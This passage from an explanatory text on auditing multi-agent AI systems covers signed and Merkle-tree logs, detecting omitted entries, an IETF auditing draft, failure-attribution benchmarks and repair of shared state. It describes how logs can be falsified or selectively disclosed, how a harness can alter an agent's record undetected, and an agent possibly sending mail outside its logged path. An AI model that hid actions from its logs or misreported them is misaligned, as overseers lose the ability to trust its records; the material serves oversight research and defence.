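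An agent shouldn't hold the key that signs its record. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents from different organisations, a separate program called the kernel holds the key and signs each entry, so the agent's code can't forge a signature. *InterSAGE* concludes that a valid signature proves the named agent performed the recorded action, unless someone has compromised the kernel. That conclusion is too strong if the kernel ever signs an agent's own account of what it did, because a false account would also get a valid signature.

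### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute every hash from that entry to the next trusted one. A *Merkle tree* makes this much shorter. A program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the *root*. For four records:

- a, b, c and d are the hashes of r3, r4, r5 and r6.
- ab is the hash of a and b together, and cd is the hash of c and d together.
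- The root is the hash of ab and cd together.

To prove that r5 is in the log, the company gives the auditor r5, d and ab. The auditor hashes r5 to get c, joins it with d to get cd, joins ab with cd, and compares the result with the root. For a log of four entries, the auditor needs two hashes besides r5, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 2²⁰ entries (1,048,576) therefore requires 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

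A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older version, in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. These are established techniques. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

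An operator could still keep two versions of its log and give X the root of one and the auditor the root of the other. Each version would pass every check, so X and the auditor would discover this only by comparing roots or by getting the root from an outside party that gives everyone the same one.

### False entries and missing entries

These methods protect an entry after someone has written it, but they don't prove that the entry was true or that the log is complete. Scout's note "X €12" would get a valid hash and signature.

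In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and made aider's harness falsify that record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. The researchers also used a language model to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

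Records can also lose content when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, either for this reason or for one other. The researchers checked 365 unaltered records and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

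Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues made one careful change in each of 115 records and asked readers which versions had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. By majority verdict, human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

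*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a stronger seal on a log can't reveal omitted entries. In one possible history, Buyer places orders A and B, both with permission. In another, Buyer also places order C without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log can't soundly conclude that every order had permission. Signatures don't help, because they cover only the entries in the log.

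Showing that an order lacked permission is easier. The auditor needs one genuine order and a complete log of permissions with no entry for that order.

### Partial answers to omission

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) requires agents' logs to record who took each action of an agreed kind, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the session. Nobody, including the operator, should be able to change or deny any of this without a checker finding the altered entry. A log that omits even one such action fails the standard. Many tools are designed to meet a weaker standard. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, protects the events it receives but explicitly doesn't guarantee that it receives them all.

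Several methods can reveal missing entries:

| Method | What it can reveal | What can still go missing |
|---|---|---|
| A log outside the agent's control | Actions that passed through the gateway but aren't in the agent's log | Actions that avoided the gateway |
| Sequence numbers | A gap, such as 41, 42, 44 | Events that never got a number; entries cut from the end |
| Receipts from both sides | A message that only one side recorded | Messages that both sides hide |
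| Outside witnesses | Entries removed after the witness saved the latest hash | Entries that nobody ever wrote |

Dai and colleagues tested a second log that recorded the messages between the harness and the model. A program compared it with the harness's own record, treating entries missing from the harness's record as omissions and entries found only there as inventions. With rules fixed beforehand, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the second log exactly, so a provider could keep the second log itself.

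The benefit depends on who runs the second log. If the purchasing company's IT department runs both, it can alter both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about tamper-evident logs, which still require outsiders to trust the operator if they stay under the operator's control.

Sequence numbers are more useful when the recipient sees them. If Buyer numbers its orders to X and skips from 7 to 9, X can ask about order 8. But if Buyer can send an order without a number, that order will leave no gap in the sequence.

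The two sides can exchange signed records, as with delivery notes. Buyer signs the order, X signs a receipt containing the order's hash, and each side keeps both documents. If the company later deletes the order from its own log, X still has proof that it existed. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares existing receipt formats and finds that in some, the signer is the agent's own platform or a proxy that the agent's operator may run. Such receipts add little evidence against the operator. In another format, the tool server signs its responses with its own key.

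A mismatch shows that something is wrong but doesn't explain it. In a constructed case from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could probably tell which of these happened.

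### A draft architecture for auditing agents

In their May 2026 Internet-Draft, Kuehlewind and Birkholz proposed an auditing architecture in which the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction, so no single party writes the whole history.

| Component | Its job | In the purchasing group |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction records | Save requests, replies and approvals | The head of purchasing asks for 500 boxes |
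| Action records | Save each action where it takes effect | X's system logs the order it received |
| Delegation records | Save who passed authority to whom | Planner authorises Buyer |
| Authorisation transition records | Save each change in permissions | The company withdraws Buyer's permission |
| Attestation | Provides evidence of which software made a record, and in what configuration | Buyer's harness was the approved version |
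| Audit store | Keeps records for auditors | An outside firm holds copies |
| Transparency log | Issues a receipt showing that a record existed when someone registered it | X can't later deny a record it registered |

The service's own records are especially valuable because they contain the request as it arrived rather than the agent's description of it. The draft also keeps the audit store separate from the agent, since an agent's record of its own actions isn't strong evidence for outsiders.

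The second version, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (September 2026), adds a simpler option in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the other agent's store over their existing connection. This requires more trust in each operator than an independent store would, but the company would at least hold X's account from the time of the order.

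The new version expires on 11 March 2027. It is still an individual proposal, not an IETF standard, and the names of its data fields are placeholders. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kuehlewind also asked the IETF for a meeting about forming a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July, according to the request's history.

The draft does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what it received, or of all the parties colluding. The security analysis is also unfinished.

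### Joining the company's log with X's

Suppose the company and X dispute order r7. Each has a signed log, and neither will hand over the whole of it. They can join the relevant parts if their agents prepared for this when they exchanged the order:

1. Buyer gives the order a *trace identifier*, which every record about the order will carry, and a *parent identifier*, which points to the record that led to it.
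2. X's agent copies the trace identifier into its own records and names Buyer's order as their parent.
3. Each company signs its part of the log and registers the root with an outside witness.
4. An auditor collects the records with that trace identifier, checks the signatures and proofs, and compares the hash of the order Buyer sent with the hash of the order X received.

If the hashes match, both companies hold the same order. If they differ, either the order changed in transit or one company is presenting a different message. An order that appears in only one log may have got lost in transit, or someone may have left it out of the other log.

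The auditor then has to put the events in order, although the two clocks may disagree. Two rules work without a shared clock: events in one log happened in the order of their sequence numbers, and a message is sent before it is received.

| Event | Logged by | Time on its own clock | Must come after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: Planner chooses X | Company | 10:00:05 | – |
| C2: Buyer sends the order | Company | 10:00:07 | C1 |
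| C3: Reporter writes the forecast | Company | 10:00:08 | C2 |
| C4: Buyer receives the confirmation | Company | 10:00:10 | C3, X3 |
| X1: X's agent receives the order | X | 09:59:50 | C2 |
| X2: X's agent reserves the boxes | X | 09:59:51 | X1 |
| X3: X's agent sends the confirmation | X | 09:59:52 | X2 |

If the events were sorted by time, X would appear to receive the order 17 seconds before Buyer sent it. The two rules give the correct order, which is C1, C2, X1, X2, X3, C4. They don't determine whether Reporter wrote the forecast before or after X reserved the boxes, because no message connects those events.

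This gap matters if the company cancels at about the moment X ships the goods. An outside timestamp helps a little because it shows that a record existed by a certain time. If the record also contains a value that a witness had just published, the record can't be older than that value. When the times are still too close to show which event came first, the two companies need a rule they agreed on beforehand. Reid and colleagues recommend that agreements name the arbitrators, the standards of evidence and the cancellation periods for high-value commitments.

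### Disclosing only what an auditor needs

The records an auditor needs depend on the claim under dispute. Zhao recommends writing down the claim before anyone reads a record, along with the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the claim. For example, to check that every order Buyer sent to X in March had a valid permission, the auditor needs the company's permission log and X's list of orders received from Buyer, but not Planner's reasoning or information about X's other customers.

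A Merkle proof helps keep neighbouring entries private because it reveals only one entry and a few hashes. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also want transparency logs to accept a hash of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere. Even then, registering the hash reveals that an interaction took place and when.

A hash on its own doesn't hide short or predictable content. If a rival knows that X's price lies between €10 and €30, it can hash all 2,001 possible prices in cents and see which one matches. To prevent this, X can add a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and give that value only to the auditor.

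Selective disclosure also makes it easy to show only favourable entries. The company could prove that Planner's approval is in its log without disclosing that the approval was later withdrawn. An auditor should therefore ask for every entry with the order's trace identifier and check the list against X's records.

### When the logs are missing

A lost log doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. In another of Zhao's cases, a company loses an hour of its permission log while moving data between storage systems. An email from that hour has no matching permission in the surviving records, but the permission may have been in the lost ones. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the case names the missing log as a separate record-keeping fault.

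*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover which agent wrote which part of a text when no other record remains. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it chooses. A reader won't notice, but an auditor with the keys can measure the pattern. The auditor's program slides a window of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) along the text, scores it against every key, and looks for places where the best match changes from one agent to another.

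The tests used Llama-3.1-8B in groups of four to six agents arranged in chains, stars and trees. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent, compared with 19% to 32% for language models given only the text. A statistical model that compared the text with a prototype for each agent reached 73% to 77% without any hidden signal. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so the new method's lead over the best alternatives was modest. On two sets of 100 mathematics problems, the signal made no statistically significant difference to the agents' accuracy.

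Ordinary editing weakened the signal only a little. Cutting the last quarter of the text reduced accuracy by 0.6%, translating the text into Chinese and back by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text by 5.6%. Real edits will probably do more harm, because in these tests the program already knew where each agent's part began and ended. The tests also didn't include deliberate attempts to remove the signal.

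Knowing which agent wrote the text is much less useful for finding which agent caused a failure. The researchers removed the agents' names from failed runs in the Who&When benchmark and asked Llama-3.1-8B, using three procedures, which agent was at fault. It was right in at most 4% of runs without the hidden signal, 22% to 24% with it, and 35% to 54% with the original names. The signal improved its accuracy at finding the faulty step by one to four percentage points.

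The method also requires every agent to add the signal as it writes, and the auditor must be trusted with all the keys. Nian and colleagues don't address deliberate removal or forgery of the signal, and anyone who stole Scout's key could presumably write text that appears to be Scout's.

Another problem arises when one agent rewrites another's text. If Reporter puts Scout's wrong price into its own words, the sentence will carry Reporter's signal. The auditor would correctly identify Reporter as the writer but would not learn where the price came from.

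## Finding the agent and step where a failure began

The agent that wrote a wrong sentence may not have made the mistake that caused the failure. *Causal attribution* means finding which agent and step produced an outcome. A person can do this by hand for ten records, but some runs have more than a hundred steps, so researchers are trying to automate it.

### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task formally. A program receives the trace of a failed run and has to name one agent and one step. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the later steps follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if:

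***Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0**

If several mistakes pass this test, the *decisive step* is the earliest of them, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

In the purchasing group, success means buying 500 boxes from the cheaper supplier.

| Step | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| r3 (Scout) | Note X's price as €21 | The table is right and Planner chooses Y |
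| r4 (Scout) | None, because the note is right | – |
| r5 (Keeper) | Enter X's price as €21 | Planner chooses Y |
| r6 (Planner) | Choose Y | Buyer orders from Y |
| r7 (Buyer) | Order from Y | The company pays €9,000 |

Four changes would have saved the run, but r3 is the earliest, so Scout is the responsible agent. Planner and Buyer acted sensibly on the information they had, so r6 and r7 arguably weren't mistakes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses fixed rules in such cases to separate the step that introduced an error from those that only passed it on.

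The answer changes if Keeper had a duty to check prices against the suppliers' pages. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reason in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that an error is still recoverable while another agent has an explicit duty to catch it, so they place the decisive step where that agent misses it. Under their definition, the decisive step would be r5 and the responsible agent would be Keeper. Every message in the trace is the same in both cases, so an investigator also needs a list of each agent's duties.

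### Who&When and its first results

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. The agents had to answer questions that required work such as searching the web and reading files. In 126 runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built group of five agents.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The labels are expert judgements about what a correction would have done, and nobody reran the agents to test them.

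The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same answers in three ways: reading the whole trace at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and using binary search. In binary search, the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left. The table shows the results when GPT-4o also knew the correct answer to the original question.

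| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole trace | 54% | 55% | 13% | 5% |
| Step by step | 35% | 34% | 26% | 7% |
| Binary search | 44% | 52% | 24% | 7% |

Reading the whole trace identified the agent most accurately, but on the generated teams it identified the step less accurately than random guessing. A combined method used the whole trace to pick an agent and then searched only that agent's steps. It found 12% of the decisive steps in the Magentic-One runs, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole trace once. These results come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so they are mainly useful as a starting point for later work.

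### Why the agent is easier to name than the step

There are usually far fewer agents than steps, so a blind guess is more likely to hit the right agent than the right step. A program can also identify the right agent for the wrong reason. Scout wrote both r3 and r4, so a program that wrongly blamed r4, the correct note about Y, would still get the agent right.

The step that introduced an error may also look less suspicious than its consequences. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this *downstream contamination* in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page, then spent the later steps on failed attempts to recover, which look worse than the click.

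The exact step is even harder to find in long traces. In the longest Magentic-One runs, which had 93 to 130 steps, the three original methods almost never identified the right step. An approximate answer can still save work. Across all the Magentic-One runs, reading the whole trace gave an answer within five steps of the expert label 43% of the time. In those cases, an investigator could find the labeled step by reading at most 11 steps.

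The methods were also more reliable over many runs than on a single run. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures in Magentic-One. A company that only wants to know which agent to improve may not need the exact step for every failure.

### What fuller traces add

The Who&When traces contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the runs, this prevents a developer from attributing the failure reliably. If the purchasing trace contained Scout's note but not X's page, nobody could tell whether Scout had misread the price or the page was wrong.

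Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, therefore includes the agents' inputs, tool results and configuration. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, including Magentic-One and the coding harness SWE-agent. Chen and colleagues tested how well a model could diagnose these failures with parts of the trace withheld. The model could search the trace and had the correct answer to the task.

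| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and configuration | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| All three | 66% | 30% |
| All three, plus reruns | 67% | 33% |

Inputs and configuration helped more together than separately, probably because a reader needs to know both what an agent saw and what its job was. The full trace improved step accuracy by 13 points, while being able to rerun the agents added only three more. Saving complete inputs is probably the better first investment for a company with a limited budget. Even with everything available, the model still got the step wrong two times out of three.

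### Trained tracers and models of order

A model trained specifically to trace failures needs thousands of labelled examples, far more than experts can produce by hand. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, generated them automatically in two ways:

- **Correcting failed runs.** An analyser model that knows the right answer corrects the first step without giving away the solution, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the analyser tries the next step. The label is the first step whose correction leads to success.
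- **Damaging successful runs.** A program corrupts one step and reruns the rest. If the run now fails, the corrupted step is the label.

This produced more than 2,000 examples, which the researchers used to train an 8-billion-parameter model by trial and error, with rewards for naming the right agent and the right step. They report that it outperformed much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. When they passed its diagnoses back to existing agent groups, the groups' performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%.

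Some of the training labels may be wrong, because the published procedure accepts a correction after a single successful rerun. An agent can succeed on a second attempt by luck, and the label will then point to a step that didn't cause the failure.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to score each step for error, rather than having a language model reason about the trace. It first turns each step's text and its agent's name into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The network reads this sequence forwards and backwards, so it can compare each step with what came before and after. The method then looks for connections between distant steps and adjusts the scores for abrupt changes and for each step's position in the run. On the generated teams in Who&When, this took 0.61 seconds per run, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest method that relied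 on a language model's reasoning. *StepFinder* also reports higher step accuracy than any rival tested.

### Step accuracy in 2026

SOAP, a method developed by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, learns from failed runs without step labels. It runs each trace through an open language model and uses the model's internal representations to score how suspicious each step looks. It then raises the scores of earlier steps that the suspicious ones drew on. To estimate which steps drew on which, it uses the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how strongly each part of a text draws on earlier parts.

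SOAP was compared with other methods on the two parts of Who&When and two parts of TraceElephant, and no method was given the correct answer to the task. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), ErrorProbe works backwards from a visible symptom and checks candidate steps by running tools.

| Method and model | Who&When, generated teams | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, generated teams | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
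|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace, GPT-4o | 15% | 7% | 16% | 6% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 21% | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| ErrorProbe, GPT-4o | 39% | 22% | 27% | 28% |
| StepFinder, Qwen3.5-9B | 16% | 13% | 18% | 7% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% | 36% | 23% |

SOAP and ErrorProbe are clearly better than the original methods, but they still miss the labelled step more often than they find it. The test sets are also small, because the researchers tested on half of each set, which left only 29 Magentic-One runs from Who&When. They also used some labelled runs to choose SOAP's settings, so SOAP still relies on some step labels.

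Results vary a lot between papers, so anyone choosing a method should test it on their own traces. In this comparison, StepFinder scored slightly lower on Who&When than GPT-4o reading step by step, although it outperformed every other method tested in its own paper. Chen and colleagues reported 23% for reading the whole trace without the correct answer on TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, compared with 6% in this comparison.

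Small trained models can compete with large ones at identifying the responsible agent. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved a 9-billion-parameter model and its harness together over several rounds in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* On TraceElephant, the model then identified the right agent 14 percentage points more often than the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Replaying a run with a changed step

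Replay can test whether a proposed correction would actually have worked. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used it to score 13 recent models on 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. They did this five times, then another five times with the agent's original action. The score is the difference:

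**causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action**

The subtraction matters because another try alone may improve an agent's result. When restarted from random steps with nothing changed, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest score was 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

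In one run, the agent handled a customer's late deliveries but sent an email that lacked required content. Nine models proposed a corrected email at step 43. With the original email, the agent succeeded in one of five continuations. With seven of the corrected emails, it succeeded in all five, so each of those corrections scored 80 points. With the other two, it succeeded in four of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, which reduced the agent's successes from three in five to none and scored −60 points.

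A model that agrees with others about the decisive step is not necessarily good at repairing it. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models named most often, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth for repair. A repair can also succeed at a later step than the one where the error began. In the purchasing group, making Planner choose Y at r6 would fix the order but leave the wrong price in Keeper's table.

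Each of these runs had a single agent, and every state in the simulated shop could be restored exactly. Real systems are harder to replay. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) warns that exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. In that case, investigators should repeat both versions of the run and check that restoring a run doesn't itself change the results.

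### How far guessing from position gets

A program can score well on some benchmarks without reading the trace. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of failed customer-service runs from τ-bench.

This happened because of how the researchers defined the labels. They marked the first action after which the task could no longer succeed. In the purchasing group, that would be the order r7 if X refuses cancellations, because until then the company could still buy from Y. But most τ-bench agents failed by giving up, and someone else could still have finished the task. For these runs, the researchers labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end.

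In a larger set of 596 failures, replay found an action that made success impossible in only 66 cases, or 11%. In the other failures, the agents still made mistakes, but none of their actions put the goal out of reach. Among failures with a confirmed step, position predicted that step hardly better than chance.

A low score can also reflect a disagreement about definitions. On one dataset, a language model named the labelled step 41% of the time. This rose to 85% after the researchers told it to count the point of giving up as the decisive step.

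Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on position alone:

**gain = the method's accuracy − the accuracy of the best position rule**

They choose the best of three rules, "always first", "always middle" and "always last", on half the runs and score it on the other half, so that the rule doesn't benefit from being tested on the same runs used to choose it. They repeat this over many random splits.

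| Runs | Best position rule | A method that reads the run | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | Last step: 88% | Detector using the agent's internal states: 53% | −35 |
| Who&When, generated teams | First step: 16% | Best published result: 52% | +36 |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Last step: 12% | Best published result: 28% | +16 |

A method with 53% accuracy can therefore be useless on one benchmark, while one with 28% shows real skill on another. By this standard, the original Who&When results look even weaker. The best of the three methods found 9% of the steps in the Magentic-One runs, fewer than it would have found by always naming the last step. On the generated teams, the baseline should perhaps be higher than the one in the table, since Zhang, Yin and colleagues report 19% accuracy for random guessing.

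The comparison also matters for trained models, as StepFinder's adjustment for position shows. A model can learn where labels usually fall in one benchmark, but this won't help on a system that fails at different points.

### When no single step is decisive

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues against asking for a single step. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 runs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had caused the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first, so they would blame different steps.

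In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks marked many reasonable answers as wrong, and that models are better at attribution than their scores suggested. This is probably true to some extent, but disagreement doesn't prove that every answer is equally good. The experts were given no shared description of a correct run, which makes disagreement more likely, and some may have made mistakes. Before any discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed reasonably well on the step where the failure began, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A clear definition and written duties would probably settle some disputes, though not all.

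In other cases, the definition itself gives a poor answer. In the earlier example where Keeper, Planner and Reporter each added 10%, the company set aside €11,979 instead of €9,000. Removing any one margin lowers this to €10,890, which is still too much, so no step is decisive. If the company accepted anything up to €11,000, removing any one margin would be enough, and the definition would pick Keeper only because it acted first.

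Two separate errors can also hide each other, because correcting only one may not save the run even though both matter. Suppose Scout misreads X's price and Buyer orders pallets instead of boxes. If someone corrects only Scout's note, Buyer orders 500 pallets from Y, and if someone corrects only Buyer's order, the company gets 500 boxes from the more expensive supplier.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such interactions with *Shapley values*, which divide an outcome among its causes. To calculate them, take every order in which someone could correct the errors, note how much each correction adds, and average the results. With two errors there are two orders:

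| Order of corrections | Added by correcting Scout | Added by correcting Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Scout, then Buyer | 0 | 1 |
| Buyer, then Scout | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each error gets half the responsibility. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added step, so for long runs a program has to estimate the shares from a sample. Validation so far has used synthetic runs with known causes. The shares don't account for agents' duties, so they can't show whether an agent should have known better.

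### Reporting several candidate steps

In and colleagues recommend listing every step where the failure could plausibly have begun, with a reason for each, and ranking the steps by the share of reviewers who marked them. Running a language model several times can help produce the list, because different runs tend to find different plausible causes. Repeated runs are useful even for a single diagnosis, because a model's answer can change between runs. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

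The list should also separate tested causes from untested ones. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* proposes that anyone who blames an item in an agent's history should either remove or replace it, rerun the agent from the same point, and report the results, or use a method whose accuracy has already been checked against such reruns. If they do neither, they should state in the report that the cause has not been verified by intervention.

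For the purchasing group, with invented results from ten reruns of each version, a report might look like this:

| Step | Correction tested | Right order, corrected | Right order, unchanged | Reviewers who marked it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r3 | Scout notes "X €21" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 3 | Scout misread the page |
| r5 | Keeper checks X's page before saving | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 3 | Nobody checked the stored price |
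| r6 | Planner checks X's page before deciding | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 3 | A large order relied on an unchecked price |

The company can fix all three problems without agreeing on a single cause. To use the report to justify a sanction, it also has to establish which of these checks were someone's duty at the time.

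## Containing a failure and repairing shared state

Once the company knows that Scout's note r3 is wrong, it has to remove the wrong price from everything that used it without throwing away sound work. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) call this stage resolution, which comes after monitoring, detecting a fault and finding its root cause. Correcting r3 alone would leave the price table, the decision and the forecast based on the old figure.

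### The repair, step by step

1. Pause the affected work. The harness stops agents from starting any step that uses the price table. Otherwise, one of them could write a new record with the wrong price while someone is still looking for the old ones. Purchases that don't need the table can continue.
2. Quarantine the suspect record. The harness hides r3 from every agent's searches but keeps it for investigators. It also has to clear the agents' contexts, since Planner may still have a copy of the table in its own.
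3. Find everything downstream. A program lists the records derived from r3, then the records derived from those, and continues until it finds nothing new. It finds r5, then r6 and r8, then r7 and r9, and quarantines them too.
4. Decide what still stands. A downstream record may be partly or wholly right, so someone has to check each one.
5. Restore or recompute. The agents redo the records that failed the check, starting with the earliest, so that none of them works from a record still awaiting repair.
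6. Test. The harness starts fresh copies of the agents with only the repaired records and gives them the same task, with ordering switched off. Someone also searches for conclusions such as "X is cheaper", because these can survive after the figure €12 has gone.
7. Resume. The agents restart with new contexts, and Buyer gets back its ability to place orders last.

Retracting r3 puts r5 to r9 in question, so six of the ten records need handling. The supplier pages r1 and r2, the note r4 and the delivery note r10 can stay unchanged, because none of them derives from r3.

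| Record | What the check finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| r3, note on X | Wrong price | Scout rereads X's page and notes €21 |
| r5, price table | X's price is wrong, Y's is right | Keeper replaces X's price only |
| r6, decision | Depends on the wrong price | Planner decides again and chooses Y |
| r7, order | An accurate record of a bad order | Keep the record and try to cancel the order |
| r8, forecast | Assumes a cost of €6,000 | Reporter recalculates it |
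| r9, summary | Repeats the decision and the forecast | Reporter rewrites those sentences |

The forecast can't be final until X replies. It should be €9,000 if X accepts the cancellation and the company buys from Y, but €10,500 if X refuses.

### Missing links and overly broad links

Suppose the harness failed to log the link from r5 to r8. The search would still reach the summary r9 through the decision r6, so Reporter would rewrite the summary. But Reporter would use the uncorrected forecast, and the new summary would recommend Y with a budget of €6,000, which is €3,000 too little.

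An overly broad link, such as one from the price table to the delivery note r10, would make Planner redo a correct note and possibly get it wrong the second time. Treating everything written after r3 as suspect would be worse, because it would leave only the two supplier pages.

A missing link usually does more harm than an extra one, because nobody checks a record that the search didn't find. It therefore makes sense to search with broad links, check the records that turn up, and redo only those that fail.

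### Truth maintenance

Researchers have studied which conclusions should survive the retraction of an assumption since the 1970s, when reasoning programs drew long chains of conclusions from assumptions that could turn out to be false. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a system that records a *justification* for each belief, meaning the other beliefs it rests on. When someone withdraws an assumption, the system follows the justifications and updates only the affected beliefs. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes Doyle's system as a separate module that maintains beliefs for a problem solver. A harness that keeps records for agents has a similar role.

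A belief stands as long as it has at least one valid justification. Suppose Planner has two reasons to buy from X, either of which would be enough: the table shows X as cheaper, and a contract commits the company to X until June. Retracting r3 removes the first reason, but the decision stands because of the contract. If the contract were then cancelled, the decision would be retracted too.

Part of a justification is easy to mistake for a separate one. Without the contract, Planner's decision depends on comparing two prices. Y's price is still correct after r3 is invalidated, but that price alone can't justify buying from X.

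Justifications can also be circular. Reporter might write "X is our cheapest supplier" in the weekly summary, Keeper might copy this into a supplier list, and Reporter might cite the list in the next summary. After r3 falls, the list and the new summary would still support each other. Both claims would fall in Doyle's system, which requires beliefs to be well founded and so counts a justification only if it leads back to something outside the circle.

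*An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a truth maintenance system that instead labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let A be the assumption that Scout read X's page correctly, B that it read Y's correctly, and C that the contract is in force. "Buy from X" then holds under {A, B} or under {C}. To drop A, the system ignores every set that contains it, and the decision still holds under {C}. The labels make it easy to compare what follows from "X €12" with what follows from "X €21" without retracting either. But the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption.

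Both systems depend on a problem solver that reports exactly which beliefs it used. Language models don't do this reliably, so a company can apply the rules of truth maintenance to them, but with less certainty.

### Checkpoints and full rollback

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the system's state at one moment, including its files, its shared memory and each agent's context. Full rollback restores a checkpoint from before the error. It needs no links between records, but it discards everything done since the checkpoint. In the purchasing group, the agents would have to redo r3 to r10, although r4 and r10 were correct. If nobody noticed the wrong price for two weeks, the group would lose two weeks of work.

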